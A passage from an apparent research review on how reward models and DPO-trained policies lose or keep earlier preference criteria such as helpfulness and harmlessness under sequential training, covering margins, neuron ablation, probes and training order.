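All the jointly trained models began with a rate of about 46%, barely better than guessing. Further training on helpfulness raised the Anthropic model's rate by 6.2 points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points. The UltraFeedback model's rate rose most after training on instruction-following, by 10.4% in the paper's text but 8.5 points in its table. According to the text, no further training raised the Hummer model's rate by as much as 3%, but the table lists rises of 3.8 and 3.6 points after training on accuracy. Only the Hummer-F model's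 rises stayed below 3 points.

These rises are modest, but the models had little preference for safe replies to lose. A reward model that goes from 46% to 52% has moved from slightly preferring safe replies to slightly preferring unsafe ones. The falls are more informative. Training on empathy cut the Hummer model's rate by almost 12 points, although harmlessness isn't one of Hummer's six criteria, so narrow training can also improve performance on a criterion it doesn't target. The researchers then trained policies with their reward models, which tests how a reward model affects a policy, not how training affects the reward model.

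### One criterion, then another

Wu and colleagues began with joint training. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, instead trained on one criterion and then on a second, with no mixing at any point. They used DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and updated only a set of added matrices (LoRA adapters) that amount to about 1% of the model's parameters. They chose four pairs of criteria and ran each pair in both orders:

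- helpfulness and harmlessness, from Anthropic's data
- verbosity and coherence, from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate ratings for several qualities
- helpfulness and harmlessness again, from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe reply
- instruction-following and honesty, from UltraFeedback

The main measure is the margin in DPO's implicit reward, with β set to 0.3 and the original chat model always used as the reference model. A positive margin means that training has raised the log-probability of the better reply relative to that of the worse one. The second measure, relative accuracy, is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counted as half.

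The original model scores exactly 50% because it ties with itself on every pair, not because it is guessing. Suppose the original model gives the better reply a lead of 5 in log-probability, and training shrinks the lead to 4. The margin is 0.3 × (4 − 5) = −0.3, so the pair counts as a failure, even though the trained model still finds the better reply more probable. A score below 50% therefore means that the preference gap shrank on most pairs, and the model may still favour the better reply on many of them. If the trained model were used as an implicit reward model, however, it would score the worse reply higher on every pair where the gap shrank, because that reward is itself a comparison with the original model.

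The table follows the first criterion through both stages.

| Dataset | First criterion | Second criterion | Margin on the first, before and after the second stage | Relative accuracy on the first, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| Anthropic | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
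| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On Anthropic's data, training on harmlessness second removed 69% of the helpfulness margin, and training on helpfulness second removed 24% of the harmlessness margin. Even after the larger loss, the helpfulness margin was above its starting point. On UltraFeedback, training on either instruction-following or honesty improved results on the other, whichever came first. After training on instruction-following alone, relative accuracy on honesty was already 84.3%, so the second stage had little to improve or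 damage.

In the fifth row, the helpfulness margin doubled even though relative accuracy fell by ten points. This can happen because very large gains on a minority of pairs can raise the average margin. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF produced harmlessness margins above 13, while helpfulness training produced helpfulness margins of about 1. A likely explanation is that safety now decides many of the helpfulness pairs, outweighing what the model learned about helpfulness without erasing it. The margin would then grow sharply where the more helpful reply is also the safer one, and shrink or turn negative where it is not.

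### Erasure, or a push in the other direction?

Bhandari and colleagues also tested each criterion after training on the other one alone. Harmlessness training on Anthropic's data lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.51 in a model that had never trained on helpfulness and by 0.50 in a model that had, so the earlier training made almost no difference to the size of the loss.

In all eight rows of the table, the second stage moved the average margin in the same direction as it moved an untrained model, though not always by the same amount. Verbosity training barely changed the coherence margin of the untrained model (−0.005) but lowered it by 0.21 after coherence training. Still, "forgetting" may be a misleading word for much of what happened on Anthropic's data. Harmlessness training appears to lower the helpfulness margin whether or not the model has already been trained on helpfulness, and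 the final margin is roughly the sum of the separate effects of the two kinds of training. If that holds more widely, developers could roughly forecast the damage by training on the new criterion alone and testing on the old one.

These results describe a policy's implicit reward, and a separate reward model might lose more of what it learned from the first criterion. In each stage, DPO penalises movement away from the model that began the stage, which discourages the second stage from undoing the first. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty. The experiments also used one base model and one random seed, and adapters may limit how much any stage can change the model. The researchers measured gradients and found little sign that the two criteria directly opposed each other during training.

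### Averages hide changes in individual pairs

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual pairs of replies from one stage to the next. For this, they measured the model's preference as the difference in average log-probability per token between the two replies, without comparing it to the original model.

When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness with Anthropic's data, the preference for the more helpful reply still grew on 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. The researchers also sorted the pairs into quarters by the strength of the preference after the first stage. The strongest quarter lost the most, 0.093 on average, while the weakest quarter was unchanged. Some of this pattern is expected, because items picked for extreme values tend to move back towards the average. But on UltraFeedback the strongest quarter gained the most, by 0.8 in one training order and 1.0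 in the other, so this tendency cannot explain all the results. Losses among strong preferences are also less harmful than they look, because a strong preference can shrink without reversing.

The choice of measure can even change the conclusion. When training on coherence followed training on verbosity, the implicit-reward margin for verbosity fell by 7%, but the preference for verbosity grew on 60.9% of the pairs by the per-token measure. Length probably explains the disagreement, because a total log-probability changes with every extra token and an average does not. This difference matters most when the criterion is verbosity.

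Changes of this kind also occur in separate reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier one was trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the later one on those datasets plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers scored all 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs with both models and checked each ranking against the human label.

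| Ranking by the earlier model | Ranking by the later model | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |

The earlier model agreed with the labels on 57% of the pairs, and the later model agreed on 74%. The later model still disagreed with the labels on 26%, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance, even though it had trained on these pairs. Eight percent of the pairs went from right to wrong, which is about one in seven of those the earlier model had ranked correctly. A developer who looked only at the 17-point rise would miss these losses.

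However, not all of these reversals are errors. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference between the two replies in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both models ranked correctly, but on only 47% of the reversed pairs. Many reversals therefore involve a doubtful label. Others probably occur because the two replies in a pair usually received very similar scores, so a small change in the scores can reverse their order. Two training runs on identical data would also rank some of these pairs differently, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

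The researchers also estimated how much each feature of a text added to its score when the other features stayed the same. In the earlier model, a harmless text scored 0.85 lower than a harmful one. In the later model, it scored 2.09 higher. The bonus for eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81. The new data therefore reversed the model's preference for harmful text but only weakened its preference for eloquence. The later model's training mix still included the old data, so this is not a pure test of sequential training. The estimates also cover only Anthropic's pairs, so they cannot show whether the model became worse at judging summaries.

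### Catastrophic reward forgetting in robots

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper, uses the term "catastrophic reward forgetting" for the severe form of this problem, in which adapting a reward model to new preferences badly degrades the reward it had learned before. Its experiments used robots that could already do a task and had to learn a new style of doing it. In one simulation, a robot arm that could already close a drawer had to learn to approach it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of movements. A robot trained on those scores avoided the left side, as intended, but might push the table instead of the drawer.

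Marta and colleagues then compared four ways of adapting the reward model, across six simulated tasks with two amounts of preference data each. In one task the robot had to press a button, and the new style was to keep its arm to the right. With 200 comparisons, plain fine-tuning led to an average return of 210 on the original task. Training on the old and new comparisons together led to 1,035, and the paper's own method, which freezes the old reward model and learns a small correction, led to 1,044. Plain fine-tuning also had the worst style score of the four, probably because a robot that never reaches the button has little chance to press it in the preferred way.

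Training on old and new data together beat plain fine-tuning on the original task in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the drawer task with 200 comparisons, where the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. Keeping the old data only partly solved the problem. On the drawer task, the researchers measured how far each adapted reward function had moved from the original, using a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best behaviour. The distance was 0.327 for plain fine-tuning, 0.311 for joint training, and 0.216 for the frozen model with its correction.

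The experiments also included real robots. A four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It came within half a metre of the target position in 2 of 20 trials after plain fine-tuning and in 13 of 20 with the frozen model. That difference depends heavily on the half-metre cutoff, because the average distances from the target were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 metres. The difference was clearer when a robot arm had to close a real drawer. The arm pushed it in by an average of 0.05 centimetres after plain fine-tuning and 2.58 centimetres with the frozen model, although no method closed it completely.

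This study goes further than the language experiments by showing that a changed reward model can make a robot perform worse. But it is weak evidence about training on a single criterion. In the simulations, a program generated the preferences from the sum of the original reward and the style reward, so the old criterion still counted in the new labels. The reward models were tiny networks with three hidden layers. The new comparisons covered a small part of what the robots could do, and too little data seems to have caused much of the damage.

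### When the first criterion survives

In the language experiments, the effect of further training depends mostly on whether the criteria are compatible. When the replies that win on the second criterion would usually win on the first too, further training does little harm and may help. Anthropic's two criteria don't meet this condition, partly because of how the company collected its harmlessness data, and both language studies that trained on them in stages found losses.

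It is less clear whether UltraFeedback's criteria conflict. Bhandari and colleagues found that they helped each other, while Wu and colleagues measured typical losses of about eight points. The first study used only two of the four criteria, so the conflict may involve the other two. Its training was also lighter, with 875 steps per stage, adapters and DPO's anchor to a reference model, while the second study used 4,000 steps of ordinary reward-model training. A dataset's conflict score therefore reflects the training procedure as well as the criteria.

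The first criterion is also easier to outweigh when it separates replies only slightly. In PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness produced margins so large that later helpfulness training did not reduce them. The helpfulness preference was weaker, and accuracy on it fell when harmlessness training came second.

How much is lost also depends on the amount and variety of the new data, as the robots show, and on whether training still uses the old data. *HPSv3++* (2026) trained an existing reward model for generated images on about 191,000 new comparisons of how attractive an image is and how well it follows the prompt. At every step, the method also computed an update from a batch of old data and removed any part of the new update that conflicted with it. Accuracy rose from about 67% on both new criteria to 74.7% for attractiveness and 79.8% for following the prompt, while accuracy on the old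 test fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. The paper does not report the same training without this protection, so we can't tell how much loss it prevented.

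## What changes inside the evaluator when a criterion is lost?

An evaluator's scores can stop reflecting a criterion for two reasons. Training may have erased information about the criterion from the model's internal state, or the information may remain but no longer affect the score. The difference matters to developers because refitting a final layer takes less work than rebuilding lost knowledge. In language models and image classifiers, the information usually remains after the behaviour is lost. In reward models, researchers have found that helpfulness and harmlessness share many neurons, but they don't seem to have tested whether a lost criterion can still be read from the model's internal state. All this evidence concerns the evaluator link.

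### One training step by hand

Take a scorer with only two inputs, an output's quality on criterion A and its quality on criterion B. Suppose that training on A has left it with a weight of 2 on A and 0 on B. In the next stage B decides every label, and the preferred output is always one unit better on B. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a learning rate of 1, a step of gradient descent adds to the weights the average over all pairs of

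σ(−margin) × (lead on A, lead on B)

where the leads are those of the preferred output and can be negative. The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the scorer gives to the wrong winner, so the pairs it gets most wrong move the weights furthest.

The result depends on how A varies in the new data. If it varies at random, the preferred output scores one unit higher on A in half the pairs and one unit lower in the rest. When it scores higher, the margin is 2 and the pair raises both weights by 0.12. When it scores lower, the margin is −2 and the pair lowers A's weight by 0.88 and raises B's by the same amount. The average change is −0.38 for A and +0.50 for B, so the weights become 1.62 and 0.50. A loses weight because it is irrelevant to preference in the new data, even though the data don't penalise it overall.

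If the developers match the two outputs in each pair on A, the lead on A is always zero and A's weight cannot change. If the output that is better on B is always worse on A, every pair has a margin of −2, and the first step gives weights of 1.12 on A and 0.88 on B.

| How A varies in the new data | Weights on A and B after one step | After five steps | With much more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.62 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 1.75 | A's weight approaches zero (blind) |
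| Not at all (matched pairs) | 2.00 and 0.50 | 2.00 and 1.60 | A's weight stays at 2 while B's grows (outweighed) |
| Always against B | 1.12 and 0.88 | −0.06 and 2.06 | A's weight is negative and keeps falling (inverted) |

With matched pairs, B's weight passes A's on the eighth step, and from then on a one-unit lead on B outweighs a one-unit lead on A. With random variation, B outweighs A for a while before the scorer becomes effectively insensitive to A.

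Theoretical work on forgetting has found similar patterns. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a model in which a network forgets a feature from its first task when that feature reappears strongly in the second task without predicting the label. It also cites a claim that tasks pulling in opposite directions do the most damage. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons are probably closest to the last row of the table, because so many of the preferred replies failed to answer. If the less helpful reply tends to be preferred, the weight on helpfulness falls and may turn negative, which would fit the below-chance scores.

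### Do real gradients oppose each other?

In the two-input scorer, the new update can point partly against the update that would improve A further. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.61 when A varies at random, 0 when the pairs match on A, and −0.71 when A always moves against B. Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine at five to eight points during the second stage of each sequential DPO run, comparing the current gradient with one computed on a fixed batch of pairs from the first criterion.

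In all eight runs the two gradients were almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. The researchers see little evidence that direct opposition between the gradients is the main cause of the losses, and think drift, an imbalance in the strength of the two signals, or the absence of the old data fits better. The labels don't contradict each other outright either. Anthropic's two sets contained no pair with its label reversed, and less than 1% of the prompts appeared in both.

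This is evidence against directly opposing gradients, but the cosine is not a very sensitive measure. The cosines were also close to zero on UltraFeedback (+0.004 and −0.001), where training on one criterion greatly improved the other. If the cosine is near zero both when training helps and when it harms, it can't identify the cause of either. A small cosine can still matter, because its effect on the old criterion is multiplied by the size of the gradients and adds up over many steps. The adapters had about 84 million trainable parameters, and two random directions in that many dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. This comparison is rough because real gradients occupy far fewer directions, but −0.007 is not necessarily noise.

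Bhandari and colleagues also measured how the adapters themselves moved. The second stage shifted them by 4.5% to 16.1% of their length, again almost at right angles to the adapter from the first stage. The researchers conclude that later training moves the adapters "sideways" instead of reversing the earlier training.

That result is weaker than it looks. Each LoRA adapter consists of two matrices, one of which starts as random numbers by default. For adapters of this size and number, those random numbers alone would have a combined length of about 48.9. The reported lengths after the first stage run from 48.8 to 49.4. If the researchers kept the default, nearly all of the first-stage adapter they measured is its random starting point, and even a second stage that exactly undid the first would look nearly perpendicular to it. On Anthropic's data, a full reversal would give a cosine of about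 −0.09, assuming both stages moved the adapter equally far. The measured value was −0.007. So the second stage did not simply reverse the first, but a partial reversal would be hard to detect. Bhandari and colleagues treat this measure only as supporting evidence, because the same adapter can be written at different scales.

*HPSv3++* uses a protective method that removes only the conflicting part of each update. In the two-input scorer, this would hold A's weight at 2 on the first step, however A varied. But at a cosine of −0.007, the part removed is less than 1% of the update's length. If gradients in reward models are generally this close to perpendicular, the method changes little at any one step, and its benefit would have to build up over many steps or come from something else.

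### Do the two criteria use the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova looked at activations instead of gradients. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a number that changes with the text. For each of their single-criterion reward models, they averaged every neuron's activation over that criterion's data and listed the top 10% of neurons. Of the neurons on at least one of the helpfulness and harmlessness lists, about 50% were on both.

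Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Random lists would overlap by only about 5% if the listed neurons were spread evenly across the layers, so the neurons must be concentrated in a few layers. The overlap between the actual lists is clearly above chance, but it may have little to do with the criteria. Some neurons are active on almost any text, and because the compared models started from the same pretrained network, these neurons would appear on both lists regardless of the reward training. A third list, made from unrelated text, would show how much of the overlap they account for.

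Tanwar and Atanasova next tested what the listed neurons do by setting their activations to zero (ablation). In the harmless-only models, this lowered accuracy by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tests and raised it slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tests and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tests. They conclude that the neurons promote the criterion their model was trained on and inhibit the other.

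The individual tests suggest a simpler reading.

| Test | Harmless-only, before and after ablation | Helpful-only, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% → 71.2% | 11.5% → 27.5% |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Refusals Dangerous | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

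Every score in the table moved towards 50%, as did every other RewardBench score that began more than five points away from 50%. Ablation also made the scores the models gave cluster around zero. One would expect both results if the neurons carry a single strong preference, such as one for refusals, that is right on dangerous requests and wrong on innocent ones. Weakening that preference would lower the high RewardBench scores and raise the low ones. The neurons clearly matter, but explaining these results doesn't require a separate mechanism that suppresses the other criterion.

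The models trained on both criteria provide a better test of competition. Tanwar and Atanasova divided the listed neurons into those shared by the two single-criterion models and those unique to one, and then ablated each group in the mixed models. Ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating either unique group lowered it by about 1 point or less. Judging by the overlap figure, the shared group is roughly twice the size of each unique group, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this wide.

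They also tried activation patching, copying activations from a single-criterion model into the mixed model while it read the same text. They did this once with the helpful-only model and once with the harmless-only model, and recorded whether the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1).

On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, while randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.375. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09. So the two kinds of training seem to have given the shared neurons conflicting roles, but almost all the evidence comes from eight harmlessness tests.

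Similarly, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that in chat models, the neurons most important for safety overlap significantly with those most important for helpfulness, but the two require different activation patterns.

A model can keep both criteria even when they share neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models preferred the refusal on 86% of XSTest's dangerous requests and the answer on 64% of its innocent ones. Neither kind of single-criterion model beat chance on both. But the mixed models had smaller margins than the single-criterion models, even where the mixed models chose correctly.

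### Can neurons conflict when gradients don't?

One study found that criteria compete for the same neurons, and the other found almost no opposition between their gradients. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tanwar and Atanasova trained all the weights of small reward models on criteria separately or jointly, while Bhandari and colleagues trained adapters for a larger chat model on criteria in sequence. Neither study took both measurements on the same model.

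Both findings could hold in a single model. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from many inputs, and conversations about cooking activate some of those inputs while conversations about piracy activate others. Helpfulness training changes the weights on the cooking inputs, and harmlessness training changes the weights on the piracy inputs. The two gradients are at right angles because they change different weights, yet one may raise the neuron's activation while the other lowers it. Anthropic's two sets cover such different subjects that something like this is plausible.

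In that extreme case, neither kind of training would harm the other. Harm comes from the inputs that the two kinds of text share, because a change made for one also affects the other. Anthropic's pairs are all assistant replies to users, so they share a good deal.

The amount that a model's weights or activations change is also a poor guide to how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many small image classifiers on a new task and tested which measures predicted forgetting of an old one. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it, and the change in activations explained 52% to 55%. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task, which explained 96%. In language models, the same measure explained 71%.

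This fits the adapter results, since the UltraFeedback runs moved furthest and lost nothing. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why larger shifts in output disrupt old knowledge. Their measure also doesn't apply directly to a reward model, which outputs a score instead of a distribution over words. The nearest equivalent would be the change in the model's predicted preferences on the new criterion's pairs.

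### Deleted, or no longer read?

A scalar reward model computes its score in a very simple last step. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it,

score = w · h + c

where h is the model's internal state at the end of the text, a list of several thousand numbers, w is a fixed list of weights and c is a constant. A criterion can disappear from the score because h no longer encodes it, or because w no longer picks out the part of h that does. The two-input scorer could only fail in the second way, since its inputs were fixed. Training a real reward model changes h as well as w.

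Researchers have several ways to tell these apart. They can freeze the model and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the criterion from h. They can keep h and retrain only the last layer. Or they can continue training and see whether the lost ability comes back faster than it could be learned from scratch.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how the two kinds of loss develop over time. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only some of its rules. The share of deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from half to almost nothing. Yet when a deleted rule appeared in their input, the models still predicted correctly what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

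The two losses also had different causes. The models stopped using the rules because the gradient consistently pushed them in that direction, while the internal representations decayed because random noise in the updates built up. This explanation predicts that cutting the learning rate to a third should make the first loss take three times as long and the second nine times as long, and the measurements agreed. Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a small model trained on English and French. After further training on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French began to decay only later. If French returned to the training data before that decay began, the model recovered it immediately, but if French returned afterwards, the model relearned it much less well.

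If evaluators behave the same way, a short second stage of training should leave what they learned about the old criterion intact but unused, and a long one should start to destroy it. The 4,000 extra steps in the *Hummer* experiments would then be more likely to erase it than the few hundred in most of the sequential DPO runs, though step counts are hard to compare across models and learning rates.

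A model sometimes regains a lost ability without retraining on any of the old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. They argue that questions about facts resemble each other, so the early updates push the model's internal states for all of them in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts are still distinct from one another, but the shared push hides them.

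To test this, Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In another run, the new facts concerned real products, whose type hinted at the manufacturer. Recall of the old facts then never recovered on its own, because the shared push remained useful. Removing the strongest direction still restored most of them.

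Preference data probably resemble the product facts more than the invented people. A broad cue such as "refusals win" keeps predicting the label throughout training, so nothing in training would remove the push. But the mechanism can't carry over to reward models unchanged, because a push that is the same for both replies in a pair adds the same amount to both scores and largely cancels out of the margin. To hide a criterion, the push would have to differ between the two replies, for example by favouring refusals over answers.

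Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found a similar recovery in models that handle both images and text. Training on counting lowered performance on unrelated tests, and later training on a different skill restored part of it. Much of the loss was a bias toward number words in the output. After learning to count, one model captioned an image with "There are 2 photos in the photo". Models did worse on the other tests as number words became more probable in ordinary captions (a rank correlation of 0.84). An evaluator could have a similar fault if a strong preference from its latest training stage outweighs knowledge it still has.

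Later training can erase some of what a model learned earlier from its internal features. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image classifiers trained on one task and then another. Realigning their internal features restored most of the accuracy on the first task, but recovery was complete for only one of the training methods. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined classifiers that had been trained to forget one class of image. Under several methods, the classifier never labeled that class correctly, but a linear probe could still identify it. Under another method, the probe identified the class only 49% of the time, so the training had damaged the representation as well as the output.

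### What remains untested in reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model on one criterion, then on another, and checked whether the first could still be read from the model's internal state. This test would be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained linear probes for individual rubric criteria on a frozen judge's internal state at the last token. Its larger training set, with 2,400 responses and about 18,000 labels, cost roughly $12, and the smaller one cost under $3.

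*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites the warning that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of a task remains, and it also retrains the last layer as a further check. Probes are even harder to interpret in reward models, because the underlying language model probably encoded something about harmful or helpful text before it saw any preference data. Researchers would have to run the same probe on the original language model and on the reward model after each of its two training stages. Only information that the first stage added and that remains after the second would count as a criterion the model has kept but stopped using.

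Nadaf tracked the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, measured along w, through the layers of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The difference reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through one model, and between 64% and 78% of the way through the other, depending on the kind of test. A criterion could therefore survive through most of the layers without showing up in the score. But the parts of the network that contributed most to the score by this measure were not the ones that changed it most when replaced. The rank correlation between contribution and the effect of replacement was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. To locate a lost criterion, researchers will need to intervene on the model as well as read its internal state.

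## Does the order of training matter?

Order often matters. When a model is trained on one criterion and then another, the later one usually has more influence. Most of the evidence comes from policies, though, so it is weak evidence about whether an evaluator loses sensitivity. Researchers use "curriculum" for three kinds of planned training order: easy pairs before hard ones, one criterion before another, and alternating rounds of training for the evaluator and the policy.

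### Easy pairs before hard ones

Starting with easy pairs, where one answer is obviously better, could give the reward model a clear first signal about the criterion, or it could teach a false cue that later pairs fail to correct. The answers in an easy pair often differ in several ways at once. For example, a reply written to be harmful may also be ruder or shorter. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly by using any of these differences, so it may learn to rely on rudeness or length instead of harm. In hard pairs the answers are more alike, which leaves fewer false cues, but annotators also mislabel these pairs more often.

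Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this order in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, training separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. For the easy pairs, they instructed a language model to write one good answer and one bad one. For the medium pairs, they matched an answer written this way with an ordinary one. The hard pairs contained two ordinary answers, which a larger model ranked. They trained each reward model in four stages, then trained a policy on its scores. GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with those of the original model.

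The table shows how often the trained policy won when both models started from Llama-3-8B. The first three rows use the same mixture of pairs, and the last uses only hard pairs.

| Training order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Stages in random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Hard pairs only, no planned order | 88% | 90% | 85% |

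Reversing the order lowered performance by 11 to 13 points. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the reversed run also ended on the instructed answers, which probably resemble the policy's own writing least. A reward model that has just trained on pairs with those answers may be poorly prepared to score the policy's answers.

Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem by sorting only the ordinary answers by difficulty. When the reward model being trained rated the difficulty, sorting raised the win rate by 1 to 7 points across three base models and three tasks. When a separate, larger reward model did the rating, sorting lowered the win rate in four of the nine cases. Order alone therefore seems to have a smaller and less reliable effect than the results in the table would imply.

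For their main results, Lin and colleagues tested each policy only on the criterion that its reward model was trained to judge. They also tested the policies on general knowledge and school mathematics, where easy-to-hard training avoided the small losses that ordinary training usually caused. The study supports easy-to-hard training as a way to learn one criterion, but it does not show how it affects a reward model's judgement of other criteria, such as whether a model trained on harmlessness can still recognise a helpful answer.

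Developers can also choose the order of the prompts a policy trains on, while keeping the evaluator the same. In *MRACL*, Liu, Huo and colleagues compared several such curricula, using a large language model to score answers on four qualities. With a fixed easy-to-hard order, performance improved quickly for about 40 steps and then deteriorated.

This study also measured harmlessness, which was not part of the reward. Between steps 50 and 100, the policy's win rate on harmlessness fell from 55.5% to 54% under one rival curriculum and from 56% to 55% under another. The test used only 200 prompts per dataset, with three answers to each, so changes this small could easily be noise.

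### One criterion before another

If later training weakens what an evaluator learned earlier, an evaluator trained on two criteria in turn should favour the second. The two-input scorer does this when the first criterion varies at random in the new data. Bhandari and colleagues found both losses and gains in their models' implicit rewards, depending on the pair of criteria.

Two papers compare the orders by looking at what the trained policy writes. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the directions in a model's weights that matter least to the first criterion and confining the second stage's updates to them. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the data with MORA, a method that merges a harmful request and an innocent one into a single prompt. One example asks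 how to get someone's car illegally towed and then asks a question about cognitive behavioural therapy, so a good reply has to refuse the first part and answer the second.

Both papers compare their method with plain DPO, starting from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3. The harmlessness data came from SafeRLHF and the helpfulness data from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is how often a safety classifier accepts the model's replies to harmful requests. The helpful win rate comes from a judge that compares answers to ordinary requests and is told to ignore harm. The starting model's helpful win rate is 50%.

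| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO, both mixed together | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |
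| MORA, harmlessness then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| MORA, helpfulness then harmlessness | 99.8% | 64.4% |

With all three methods, the model did better on each criterion when it was trained on that criterion last. Under plain DPO, the order changed the harmless rate by about 19 points and the helpful win rate by 10. Training on helpfulness second removed more than three quarters of the harmlessness gain, and training on harmlessness second removed a little over half of the helpfulness gain.

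Harmlessness training lowered the helpful win rate by about 14 points in the starting model and by about 15 in the model already trained on helpfulness. As in Bhandari and colleagues' results on Anthropic's data, the second stage had much the same effect with or without earlier training to undo. Helpfulness training, by contrast, lowered the harmless rate by only 8 points in the starting model but by 34 in the model trained on harmlessness. The model trained on harmlessness had more room to fall, since it began at 90% rather than 47%, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the second stage undid much of the first.

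Both papers claim "strong robustness to training orders", but they base this on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which hides a clear effect of order on helpfulness. Both methods protected harmlessness well in either order. OrthAlign cut the difference in harmlessness between the two orders from 19 points to 5, and MORA cut it to less than 1. The difference in helpfulness was still about 9 points with both methods, compared with 10 under plain DPO.

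The papers are not independent replications, since they share an author and the DPO figures in their order comparisons mostly match. One of those figures is also uncertain, because *OrthAlign* lists the harmless rate for DPO with harmlessness first as 66.5% in its two-criterion results, but the average in its order comparison fits the 56.5% that Huang and colleagues report. If 56.5% is right, training on harmlessness last gives plain DPO the better average, 68.7 against 64.4, but if 66.5% is right, the two orders average about the same.

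Mixing the two datasets did not solve the problem under plain DPO, and the scores were almost the same as when training on harmlessness first. The results differed when Huang and colleagues built new preference pairs from the starting model's own answers to helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt, preferred the best safe answer and rejected the worst unsafe one, or the worst safe one if none was unsafe.

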